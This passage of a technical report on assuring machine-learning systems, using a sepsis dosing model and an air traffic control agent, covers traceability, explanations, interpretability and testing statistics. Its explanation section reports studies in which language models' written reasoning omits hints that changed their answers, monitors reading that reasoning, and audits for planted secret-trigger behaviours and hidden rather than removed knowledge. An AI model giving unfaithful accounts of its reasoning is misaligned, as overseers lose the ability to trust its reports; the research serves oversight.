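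In this small example, anyone can find the peak by reading the formula. A real network has thousands or billions of such pieces and many inputs. Even 20 inputs with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations.

The peak is invented, but real models have similar faults. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) describes image classifiers that give a wrong answer after changes too slight for a person to notice. Some well-known altered images no longer caused errors once their pixel values were rounded to whole numbers, as image files require, but researchers then found changes that survive rounding. These images had to be searched for, so they show that a model can fail on inputs between those tested, but not how often a hospital would encounter such a failure. The sudden dose changes that Jia and colleagues found in their sepsis model are more relevant evidence, although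 the patients' condition may also have changed between doses.

Adelard notes that AI components, like other software, normally give the same output each time they receive the same input. The second model above would recommend 0.66 at a pressure of 62 every time, but repeating that test would not show what it recommends at 61.5. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues instead that neural networks do not meet DO-178C's assumption that the same input always gives the same output. That is true of chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but not of that model. The paper also quotes a better description from a European aviation project on neural networks, which called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

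### What a requirement can still lead to

Adelard expects developers to derive requirements for the training data, the test data and the learning algorithm from what the whole component must do. But developers cannot trace those requirements to identifiable parts of the trained model that fulfil them. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already observed that a network's code is not comparable to ordinary code. Much the same arithmetic can run a dosing model or a road-sign detector, and the two differ in their learned numbers. Aravantinos and Diehl proposed substitutes for the missing traceability links and a way to document the trial and error of development.

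For example, the sepsis model might be required to give suitable advice for patients with bleeding around the brain, who sometimes need unusually high blood pressure. The developers could point to the records of such patients in the training data and to test results for others like them. From this, an assessor could tell that the team had considered these patients and tried the model on a sample, but not whether the model responds to the bleeding or to something that often accompanies it, such as a particular sedative.

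Tracing backward from implementation to requirements is harder still. Adelard gives the example of a model that should find abnormalities in X-ray images but learns to recognise the hospital name printed on them, because most of the abnormal images came from one hospital. A reviewer of ordinary code would find a routine for reading hospital names and ask which requirement it served, but a trained model contains no such routine. Testing might not reveal the problem either, because developers often set aside part of the same collection for tests, and those images would carry the same names.

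Engineers have nevertheless fitted some learned components into conventional processes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that aviation developers have done this for selected uses, including a system that classifies runway signs, up to design assurance level C. Level C is the middle of five levels and covers software whose failure would reduce safety margins but would not be expected to kill anyone. The usual verification methods are not enough for learned components above that level.

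### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, offers a different kind of chain. Traditional safety analysis follows a fault in a component to an error in the system's state and then to a failure. Burton adapts this sequence for models that learn from labelled examples. The steps are easier to follow with a sepsis case:

1. **Cause:** the training records include very few patients with bleeding around the brain.
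2. **Insufficiency:** the trained model has not picked up that high blood pressure can be deliberate.
3. **Triggering condition:** such a patient arrives on the ward.
4. **Erroneous output:** the model recommends stopping the vasopressor.
5. **Failure:** no later check withholds the recommendation, and the doctor sees it.

The insufficiency may go unnoticed for months, until a patient who triggers it arrives. Each step also suggests a remedy, so the team can collect more records, search for triggering patients during testing, or add a check that withholds advice for certain diagnoses.

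Burton expresses the safety requirement as a contract. For every input i,

if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) must be true.

A is the set of assumptions about how people will use the system, M(i) is the system's output, and G is what that output must satisfy. Nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic model, so Burton replaces it with a measured failure rate:

λ = (tested inputs that meet A but break G) ÷ (tested inputs that meet A)

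The system is acceptable if 1 − λ reaches an agreed minimum. The result depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose. Suppose G requires the dose to be within 0.05 of the straight line in the earlier example. The model with the peak breaks G at one of the five pressures from 60 to 64, so λ is 20%. If the testers leave out 62, λ is zero. The formula also counts every test equally, although some kinds of patient are far more common on a ward than others. Burton accepts that nobody can know the true mix exactly.

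The insufficiency is the weak point in the causal model. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to a fault in the code. Engineers usually have to infer an insufficiency from the errors it seems to explain, so two teams could look at the same errors and name different insufficiencies. Burton expects the links to rest on engineering judgement and measured correlations. Measuring those correlations requires experiments that change one thing at a time, which the retraining of Jia and colleagues' model did not do. Burton's framework is therefore better at organising a search for causes than at proving which cause was responsible. It would also need adapting for sepsis models that use reinforcement learning, which Burton expects to be possible.

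### Four kinds of opacity

People call a model a "black box" for several reasons, and solving one of these problems can leave the others untouched.

| Problem | Example from sepsis | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown requirements | Doctors cannot state the right dose for every patient | More medical research, or a narrower task |
| Unreadable internals | Nobody can follow how the learned numbers turn a patient's readings into a dose | A simpler model, or methods that look inside a complex one |
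| Unpredictable failures | Testers cannot say which patients will get bad advice | Wider testing, or limits on the possible doses |
| No agreed definition of failure | Two doctors choose different doses and can defend both | Agreement on doses that are clearly wrong |

Doctors can follow every step of a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, and still disagree about whether the dose it recommends is right. Conversely, a hospital could cap the dose recommended by a model whose workings nobody can follow, and be certain that the recommendation will never exceed the maximum. ONR's 2021 report draws a similar distinction between understanding why a system acted and being able to predict what it will do.

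Sometimes a model's internals are hidden for a commercial reason. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study, one participant first described a neural network as a black box by nature, but later explained that the supplier did not want to reveal the details. A better contract could solve part of that problem.

The lack of an agreed definition of failure is a particular problem for advice. A controller might separate two converging aircraft by turning one, telling one to climb or slowing one down, so an agent that recommends an unusual turn may have found a better solution or made a mistake. Adelard warns that the first steps of an unconventional plan can look exactly like a failure and lead people to intervene. Everyone would agree that some outcomes are failures, such as two aircraft coming closer than the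 minimum distance. A team can count those, as Festor and colleagues did with clearly dangerous doses, but the count leaves out advice that is merely poor.

ONR's 2021 report suggests three levels of understanding for the people responsible. At the lowest, they know how reliable the product is in their setting, how the supplier measured this, roughly how the method works and whether the product keeps learning. At the middle level, they also know in detail what the training data cover and, broadly, why the system made a decision. At the highest, they can walk through individual decisions step by step. The report describes the first two levels as feasible in 2021 and the third as beyond most commercial products. It suggests the required level could depend on the system's autonomy and on how much safety relies on it, so people might need less understanding of a system that only advises than of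 one that acts.

### The comparison with human judgement

A doctor's judgement is opaque too. She can give reasons for a dose, but nobody can confirm that those reasons produced it. Hospitals let her prescribe because of her training, examinations and record, and it is reasonable to ask why they should not accept a model on the same terms. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) presents a philosophical version of this argument, known as reliabilism. If a model is right more than 90% of the time, someone who believes its outputs has more than a 90% chance of being right, and this seems to justify the belief even if nobody can explain how the model works.

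Much of the comparison between the doctor and the model holds. Uncertainty about the right dose and disagreement about what counts as a failure come from medicine, and they affect the doctor as much as the model. The doctor's internal workings are no easier to inspect than the model's. In some ways the model is easier to examine, because a team can run it on thousands of old cases without endangering anyone.

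The comparison is weaker for predicting failures. An examiner tests a candidate on a limited number of cases and assumes that good answers will carry over to similar ones, which long experience with people supports. A doctor who treats pressures of 61 and 63 sensibly does not normally choose four times the dose at 62. Doctors do make wild errors, such as misplacing a decimal point, but pharmacists and nurses know these slips and watch for them. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* argues that robustness matters as well as accuracy, and relates this to a condition that philosophers place on knowledge, that the belief could not easily have been false. The model with the peak gives the right dose at 61, but it would fail this condition because a tiny change in the patient would have produced a dangerous answer.

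A doctor who learns that she undertreats patients at a pressure of 70 does not start giving different doses at 50, but correcting a model at one pressure may change its recommendations at another. A doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, whereas a fault in a model can affect every hospital that uses it. Adelard raises this problem of shared faults for identical AI systems that share a task, and doubts that small variations in training would reliably make their errors independent.

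ONR's 2021 report experiments with applying the nuclear industry's principles for human operators to machines. Staff competence becomes evidence from engineering tests, and fitness for duty becomes a procedure for checking that the system suits a new task. The report calls the exercise speculative and suggests that engineering principles might work better. It also deals with systems that replace a person completely, whereas a system that only advises is more like a colleague whom a doctor consults. Over months the doctor learns which cases the colleague handles well, and he can tell her when a patient is outside his experience. Some models produce a confidence figure that seems to give the same kind of warning, but Adelard found little evidence that these figures match the probability of being right.

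## Explanations and interpretability as evidence

A doctor who cannot trace how a model got from a patient's readings to a dose may still see a reason on the screen, such as "low arterial pressure" or a paragraph of medical argument. If the reason is true, it could make up for some of the missing trace. But software can choose the dose in one way and produce the reason in another, so a medically sensible reason may have had nothing to do with the dose. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. A doctor can judge whether a reason is plausible by reading it, but finding out whether it is faithful takes an experiment on the model.

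Before an explanation can serve as evidence in a safety case, the developer has to state which claim it supports and provide evidence that it is accurate enough to support that claim.

### An agent that recommends clearances

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It describes an agent from Project Bluebird, which the Institute runs with the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls high-altitude traffic over the UK. The agent recommends turns, climbs and descents to a controller, who can accept, change or reject each one and who alone speaks to the pilots. In the case study, the agent has passed an examination adapted from the one for trainee controllers and enters a supervised trial in one sector of the London Area Control Centre. The trial is hypothetical, and so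 far the agent has only worked in simulation.

The agent receives a short list of numbers describing the traffic, including bearings, distances, each aircraft's deviation from its route and the time since the last instruction. A neural network turns this list into a probability for each possible action. It has two hidden layers of 64 units, each of which combines its inputs into one number. The network's roughly 8,320 learned numbers would fit on a couple of dozen printed pages, but nobody could learn from reading them why it recommended a left turn. A second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Neither network would change during the trial.

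*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the agent, which were much simpler than the proposed trial and used one or two Boeing 757s in an artificial sector. The agent learned to steer with only five actions, such as small changes of heading. A separate program then combines a burst of small turns into one instruction, because a controller would tell a pilot to turn left 30 degrees once, not ten degrees three times. This makes explanation harder, since the controller sees one clearance but the network made several choices, each from slightly different inputs. An explanation of one choice may not account for the whole turn.

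### Signals from the agent itself

The Institute's main candidates for explaining the agent are its reward components, the critic's estimate, the spread of its probabilities, and its response to altered inputs. The Institute describes all of these methods as still under investigation.

The reward has three components: staying near the centre of the route, keeping aircraft apart, and avoiding unnecessary instructions. Suppose that developers could estimate the future reward from each component separately. With invented numbers, a comparison of two actions might look like this:

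| Action | Route | Separation | Few instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present heading | 10 | −8 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn left | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |

The turn has the higher total because it avoids the separation penalty. If the designers had given separation half as much weight, keeping the heading would have scored 6 and the turn 5. Such a table could support the claim that the reward puts separation ahead of route-keeping. It does not show that the agent learned this priority, because training may not find the best behaviour. Developers would check whether the agent learned it by retraining with different weights and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changed as expected from the table. They would also have to train a separate estimate for each part of the reward, because the critic produces a single total.

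Reward analysis cannot reveal a danger that the designers left out of the reward. Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier work in which the reward penalised only actual losses of separation. An agent trained this way could leave two aircraft on converging courses and turn one at the last moment. Carvell and colleagues instead required their agents to put aircraft on courses that would stay five nautical miles apart without further instructions. Noticing the flaw in the earlier reward requires knowledge of air traffic control.

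The critic's estimate could serve as a live warning, because a sudden fall suggests that the situation is getting worse. But the reward also covers route-keeping, so the estimate might fall when an aircraft safely leaves its route to avoid a storm. The critic also learned from the same simulated traffic as the agent, so both may be wrong in a situation that the simulation never included. The assurance case therefore needs to show that the signal gives the controller or a safety officer enough warning of poor recommendations. A test of this claim would count how often a fall came before a poor recommendation, and how many poor recommendations came without one.

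The spread of the probabilities, known as policy entropy, measures how strongly the network favours one action:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each action, and the sum runs over all the actions. If five actions are equally likely, H is 2.32 bits, the maximum. If one has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each, H is 0.32 bits. A high value could prompt the controller to look more closely, but it does not always signal a problem. When a left turn and a right turn would both be safe and each has a probability of 50%, H is 1 bit. H can also be low when the recommendation is dangerous, because the network can give a dangerous turn a probability of 96%. Before a safety case could rely on entropy, experienced controllers would have to grade many recommendations so that engineers could see whether the poor ones had higher values.

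Altering the inputs is the easiest method to check. In the Institute's example of an explanation this method could produce, the agent recommended turning aircraft A left because aircraft B was closing from the right, and would not have done so if B had been five nautical miles further away. Anyone with the frozen network can verify this by running it again. Making a realistic change is harder. Moving B usually also changes its distance from its own route and its bearing to the next navigation point, so an engineer who edits only the distance between the aircraft may be testing a traffic situation that could not exist. It is safer to move B in the simulator and recalculate every input, though the result still applies only to that traffic situation.

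### Three people with different questions

The Institute's proposed top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable to the degree necessary for controllers, the engineering team and the aviation authorities. Each group would need different information after the same recommendation.

| Person | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Why turn this aircraft, why now, and why by 30 degrees? | The conflict ahead, in the standard phrases controllers use with pilots |
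| Developer | Why did the network prefer this turn to a climb? | Action probabilities, the critic's estimate, the inputs that changed the result |
| Regulator | Does the agent meet the standard for this work? | Test results linked to competency standards, and records of who chose the reward and why |

The controller has seconds to decide, so a long explanation would compete with watching the traffic. Without any explanation, though, the controller may drift into passive monitoring and lose track of the traffic. Finding out whether operators read explanations, and decide better when they do, requires experiments with people.

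The best justification for the controller may come from a separate tool rather than from the network. Carvell and colleagues describe existing tools that predict conflicts and let British controllers try out a clearance before issuing it. Such a tool could show that the recommended turn keeps the aircraft apart, which would be a reason to accept the turn even if the network had recommended it for some other reason. The developer still needs to know what led the network to recommend the turn, because another recommendation may depend on the same factor.

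The proposed top claim also has a weakness as a safety argument, because an agent could make a series of bad turns and still satisfy it by giving clear, faithful reasons for them. The phrase "to the degree necessary" sets no testable limit, much like the sepsis requirement that dose changes be "close to clinician practice".

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A common method uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs take the place of the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, such as ordinary traffic.

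Suppose that the air traffic agent gives a left turn a probability of 0.90. Engineers want to divide the credit between the distance to the other aircraft and the angle to the next navigation point. They run the network with each input at its baseline value or its actual value, and get these invented results:

| Distance | Angle | Probability of a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.10 |
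| Actual | Baseline | 0.50 |
| Baseline | Actual | 0.20 |
| Actual | Actual | 0.90 |

The effect of the distance depends on which input the engineers change first. If they change the distance first, the probability rises by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50. If they change it second, the probability rises by 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90. The Shapley value of the distance is the average of these increases, 0.55. For the angle, the increases are 0.10 and 0.40, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

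The formula always produces that total, so the total is no evidence that the explanation is useful. It also hides how the inputs work together. Changing one input alone raises the probability by 0.40, and changing the other alone raises it by 0.10. Changing both adds another 0.30, which the formula splits equally between them.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If the engineers compare the present traffic with a busy sector where the other aircraft is already this close, the distance does not change, so its share is zero and the angle's share is 0.40. This calculation attributes the turn entirely to the route, while the earlier one attributed it mainly to the other aircraft, although the network and the traffic are the same. A safety case would therefore have to justify its baseline.

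Engineers can check an attribution by resetting one input and running the model again. In the first calculation, resetting the distance cuts the probability by 0.70 and resetting the angle cuts it by 0.40. The ranking is therefore right, but neither drop equals the input's Shapley value. Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of inputs. Carvell and colleagues' two-aircraft steering task has about ten inputs, which gives 1,024 combinations, and a model that takes images as input has far too many to try. Estimating the values from fewer runs adds errors.

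Attribution could support the claim that the agent relies on separation rather than on some accidental feature of the simulation. For this, the Institute suggests permutation importance, which shuffles one input across many situations and measures how much the agent's performance falls. The case study reports no results from this or any other attribution method, so there is not yet any attribution evidence to cite for this agent.

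### Reasons in ordinary language

Many large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. The study added a hint to a multiple-choice question and looked for cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, a faithful account should mention the hint.

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of influenced answers, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to an opinion the user seemed to hold, but only 35.5% of those that invited consistency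 with an earlier answer.

Jia and colleagues' sepsis workflow asked the doctor to choose a dose before seeing the recommendation. If a language model were given the doctor's choice, it might recommend the same dose for that reason but cite the patient's blood pressure in its explanation. A developer could test for this by changing the doctor's choice and keeping the patient's readings the same.

The percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even a perfect score would show only that the models mention planted hints, not that they mention everything else that affected the answer. The hints also appeared in examination questions, so the rates cannot be used as estimates for clinical advice.

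Operators also usually see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. With a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that the models systematically suppress the information. Part of the gap may arise because final answers are shorter and leave out detail of every kind, but the operator misses the information either way. Reading the reasoning would not completely solve the problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, cites research that probed models' internal activity and found that some models settled on an answer early, then kept producing reasoning that did not affect it.

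Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that written reasoning can help people detect unsafe behaviour even when it is not a complete account. The safety case could then include a claim that a monitor reading the text catches a measured share of problems, which testers can check by planting problems. It could not include a claim that the text gives the reason for a recommendation. A developer might also attach a separate language model to the air traffic agent to narrate its choices, but even a faithful account of that model's own reasoning would not explain the agent's network.

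### Looking inside the network

Another approach is interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes interpretability evidence among the types a safety case may use, but also states that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks cannot be interpreted in causal terms. Research published later in 2026 makes that statement look too strong, at least for individual neurons, the units that make up much of a network.

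For years, many researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated ideas, citing examples such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They therefore trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the ideas, but it was unclear whether these described the original models correctly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons can describe its computations with as few parts as the autoencoders need. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the earlier evidence, and that the cat and car neuron, for instance, responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines.

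According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata estimated that nearly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this defined a single job too loosely.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. They used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made Qwen's predictions worse, and then replaced its activity with values simulated from the description. In the range where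 the neuron was most active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. A description that has passed such tests is much better evidence than one that merely sounds right. But random text is an easy comparison, and some neurons have rare second uses, such as one that mostly deals with Colorado but occasionally with tornadoes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They also found a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel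 writer John. An automatic description of when this neuron activates did not mention John, so someone who relied on it would have missed what the neuron does.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An operational recommendation probably depends on many neurons too, and an engineer could understand each one and still misjudge their combined effect. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

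Many claims in a safety case are that something never happens, for example that no traffic pattern makes the agent turn one aircraft towards another. Finding a neuron that tracks the distance between aircraft would support the claim that the network represents this distance, but finding no dangerous mechanism is weak evidence that none exists unless researchers know how often their search finds mechanisms that do exist. They can measure this by planting mechanisms in test models and counting how many the search finds.

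The air traffic agent may be a good system to try this on, because it has only 128 hidden units and an engineer could switch off each one in thousands of simulated conflicts. The 2026 studies looked at language and image models, so it is unknown whether the agent's units have meanings a controller could name.

### Why explanation alone is not enough

Adelard considers an explanation appropriate for an operator only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and judges that current explainable AI does not meet this condition. Adelard also doubts that models will be able to explain themselves in terms that suit human thinking, because their behaviour comes from data and not from a model of the plant. It makes an exception for simple models, such as decision trees. The results on neurons give researchers better tools, but they do not overturn this judgement, because a control room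 operator cannot work through a list of neurons before accepting a plant adjustment.

*International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in which regulators, plant operators and developers worked on a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. They similarly concluded that explainable AI is essential for supporting a safety justification but insufficient by itself for uses with high safety implications. For those uses, they still wanted defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers against the same accident.

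Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives examples of such barriers. Fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could act as a second opinion beside conventional methods. The conclusion rests on experts' discussion of a mock case over two workshops, not on an experiment, but it fits the evidence on written reasons. If even the best model in Young's test failed to mention the hint in about one in ten of the answers the hint influenced, a plant needs another way to catch bad advice when the explanation is misleading.

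### Finding defects and investigating incidents

Explanations can still help engineers find faults, because a method does not have to be complete to do so. With the hypothetical X-ray model that learned to recognise a hospital's name, an attribution that highlighted the name would give them a reason to cover it up and run the model again. If the diagnosis changed, they would have found a defect, whatever the faults of the attribution method. They would learn much less from an attribution that highlighted nothing suspicious.

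*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a model that has had further training with its counterpart in the original model, which can help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The behaviours in the test models were planted, such as a response to a secret trigger, so we cannot tell from the result how many unknown ones the method would miss. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained with other methods to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. When a developer claims to have removed something from a model, an auditor could therefore use this test as well as an ordinary exam.

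Engineers can also use these methods to check the assumptions behind a design. Jia and colleagues could not tell how much their sepsis model's extra input, the relative change in dose, had helped to reduce sudden changes. An engineer could hold that input constant in the retrained model and count the sudden changes again. If the number barely changed, the model would hardly be using the input, and the claim that it helps control the hazard would lose its support.

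After an incident, investigators know which recommendation to examine and can take as long as they need. Suppose the air traffic agent recommends a turn that brings two aircraft too close, and one flight plan was out of date. The Institute warns that the agent and the controller might both have no obvious sign of such a fault. If the trial team has stored the inputs and the exact version of the network, investigators can rerun the network with the correct flight plan. If it then recommends a safe turn, they can identify the outdated plan as a cause. They can repeat the test on other stored traffic to measure how often an outdated plan would lead to a dangerous turn.

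## Demonstrating performance

An explanation can help engineers find a fault, but a hospital considering a sepsis recommender also needs to know how often its advice is good. Developers can gather this evidence in steps, starting with old records and ending with everyday use. Each step is closer to real conditions than the last, but usually costs more and puts more people at risk if the advice is bad. At every step, testers still have to make assumptions about things they don't observe.

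| Step | What testers observe | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test: the model runs on past records | Its recommendation, the operator's actual choice and what happened next | What would have happened if the operator had followed the recommendation |
| Simulation: the model makes choices in an artificial setting | The simulated consequences of its own choices | That real patients, aircraft and people behave like the simulated ones |
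| Silent running: the model receives live data but operators do not see its advice | How it copes with late, missing or wrong data | The effect of following the advice, and how operators would respond to it |
| Supervised trial: operators see the advice under extra supervision | Real outcomes | That the results will hold elsewhere and after the extra supervision ends |
| Service record: the system is in everyday use | Real outcomes over months or years | That people notice and report failures, and that the model and its setting stay the same |

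### Past records and actions nobody took

Old records are a good test of a model's predictions. If a model predicts that a patient's kidneys will fail within two days, testers can look up whether they did. Recommendations are harder to test. Suppose a doctor gave a patient a low dose of vasopressor and she survived, but the model would have recommended a high dose. She might have recovered sooner on the high dose, or she might have had a stroke. Testers can't find out from the records, because she never received that dose.

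Testers could look for similar patients who did receive the high dose. But doctors tend to give more of the drug to sicker patients, who are more likely to die even if the drug helps them. Testers can adjust for differences recorded in the database, such as age and blood pressure, but not for something the doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods for estimating how well one way of deciding would have done from records of decisions made another way. A "policy" here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the records in which people happened to do what the new policy would have done:

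V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × Gᵢ

wᵢ = the product, over every step t in record i, of π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ b(aₜ | sₜ)

V is the estimated value of the new policy, n is the number of records, and Gᵢ is the total reward in record i. At step t, the patient was in condition sₜ and received treatment aₜ. π is the probability that the new policy would have chosen that treatment, and b is the probability that the doctors would have.

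As an example with a single decision, suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients, of whom 15 survived, and a low dose to the other 80. The model would give everyone the high dose. Each high-dose record gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and each low-dose record gets a weight of zero. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the estimate is (15 × 5) ÷ 100, or 75%, which is the survival rate of the 20 patients who received the high dose. That rate applies to all 100 only if the doctors had no unrecorded reason for choosing those 20.

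The estimate becomes much less stable over a course of treatment. Suppose a policy always recommends the same dose for the same condition, and doctors had a 50% chance of choosing that dose at each step. The chance that a record matches the policy at all ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. At the four-hour intervals common in sepsis research, ten steps cover only 40 hours. Each fully matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get zero.

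With 10,240 patients, testers can therefore expect about ten matching records. If exactly ten match and eight of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%. One more death would reduce it to 70%. If 13 records matched and 11 of those patients survived, the estimate would be 110%, which is impossible. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which would give 11 ÷ 13, or 85%. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but it still depends on only 13 patients. Other methods fill the gaps with a learned model of how patients respond to treatment, so their estimates are only as good as that model.

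### The AI Clinician's estimated values

Festor and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to compare three policies for treating sepsis. The median estimated value was 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for a version they retrained with penalties for unsafe doses, and 0 for the clinicians. These values are on the scale of the reward function, which gave a negative reward for a death, and are not survival rates.

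The gap between the clinicians and the models looks enormous. If survival scored 100 points and death scored -100, for example, a value of 99.5 would mean that 399 of every 400 patients survived, and a value of 0 would mean that half of them died. Better dosing is very unlikely to make that much difference in sepsis, so the gap is a reason to suspect the estimate. Any error could come from a shortage of matching records, unrecorded differences between patients or something else in the calculation.

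The ranges around the values do not remove this doubt. Festor and colleagues recalculated the values on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The middle half of the results ran from 99.5 to 99.5 for the original model and from 89.2 to 90 for the retrained one. Resampling shows how much an estimate depends on which of the recorded patients are included. If the few matching patients had all survived, the variant that divides by the sum of the weights would give the same perfect result on every resample, however unusual those patients were.

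The difference between the two models is easier to explain, because the retrained model's score includes penalties that the original's does not. Festor and colleagues point out that this alone should lower its score. The retrained model made unsafe recommendations at 1.9% of decision points, and each carried a 30-point penalty, so it lost an average of nearly 0.6 points per decision. Over 16 decisions, or less than three days at four-hour intervals, the loss would be about 9 points, almost the entire gap between 99.5 and 90. The gap is therefore not evidence that safer advice would lead to more deaths.

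A safety case could cite these values as evidence that the penalties did not ruin the model by the developers' own measure, but not that patients would be more likely to survive. Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of following safe or unsafe recommendations, because off-policy evaluation is difficult. They also note that sepsis has no high-performance simulator for exploring the limits of safe treatment, so a developer cannot easily estimate those outcomes with simulated patients.

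### How much testing a claim needs

Testers can count clear failures, such as a dose above the pharmacists' maximum, without knowing what would have happened to the patient. The more tests they run, the stronger the claim the count can support.

Let p be the probability that a recommendation fails. If the recommendations are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a result that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the system were as bad as p, so they set

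(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To claim at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations fail, testers need about 30,000 recommendations without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000.

If one recommendation fails, the testers need a longer run. The single failure could be any of the n recommendations, so the chance of at most one failure is

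(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−np) × (1 + np)

If the test allows one failure, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 4.74/p recommendations, or about 47,400 for the 1 in 10,000 claim. Allowing two failures raises this to about 63,000. Before they start, the testers should decide how many failures they will accept, because otherwise they could keep extending the test until the result looked good.

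The calculation also depends on four conditions.

**Independent cases.** Suppose the 30,000 recommendations come from 1,000 sepsis patients, each of whom received 30 over five days. If the model tends to be either right or wrong about a patient throughout the stay, the test is closer to 1,000 independent cases than to 30,000. It would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 333 patients.

Test cases need to match the operating domain, with the same range and mix of conditions as real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, separate testing that measures reliability from testing that looks for bugs. Testers looking for bugs pick difficult inputs on purpose, so the resulting failure rate does not describe ordinary use. A random sample of ordinary cases gives a failure rate that does describe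 ordinary use, but only in the place the sample came from. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models that predict sudden kidney damage, found that the models performed worse on outside data.

The test count applies only to an unchanged model. If engineers find a failure after 20,000 tests and retrain the model to fix it, they have to start the count again. A change in the patients or the equipment can also undermine the count, even if the model stays the same.

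If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 30,000 recommendations with no noticed failures support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate. When the failures are merely poor advice, reviewers may not know what share of them they notice.

Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each test by also examining small variations of the tested input. They combine how often each type of input occurs in use with how consistently the model classifies inputs near it. This would help with a model like the earlier one, whose recommended dose jumped at a pressure of 62. But the method applies to classifiers, which should usually give slightly different images the same label. To use it on a dosing model, engineers would first need to decide how much the dose may change between similar patients.

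### Averages and hard cases

An average can hide poor advice for unusual patients, as in this invented comparison of a model with doctors:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's poor recommendations | Doctors' poor decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1% | 3% |
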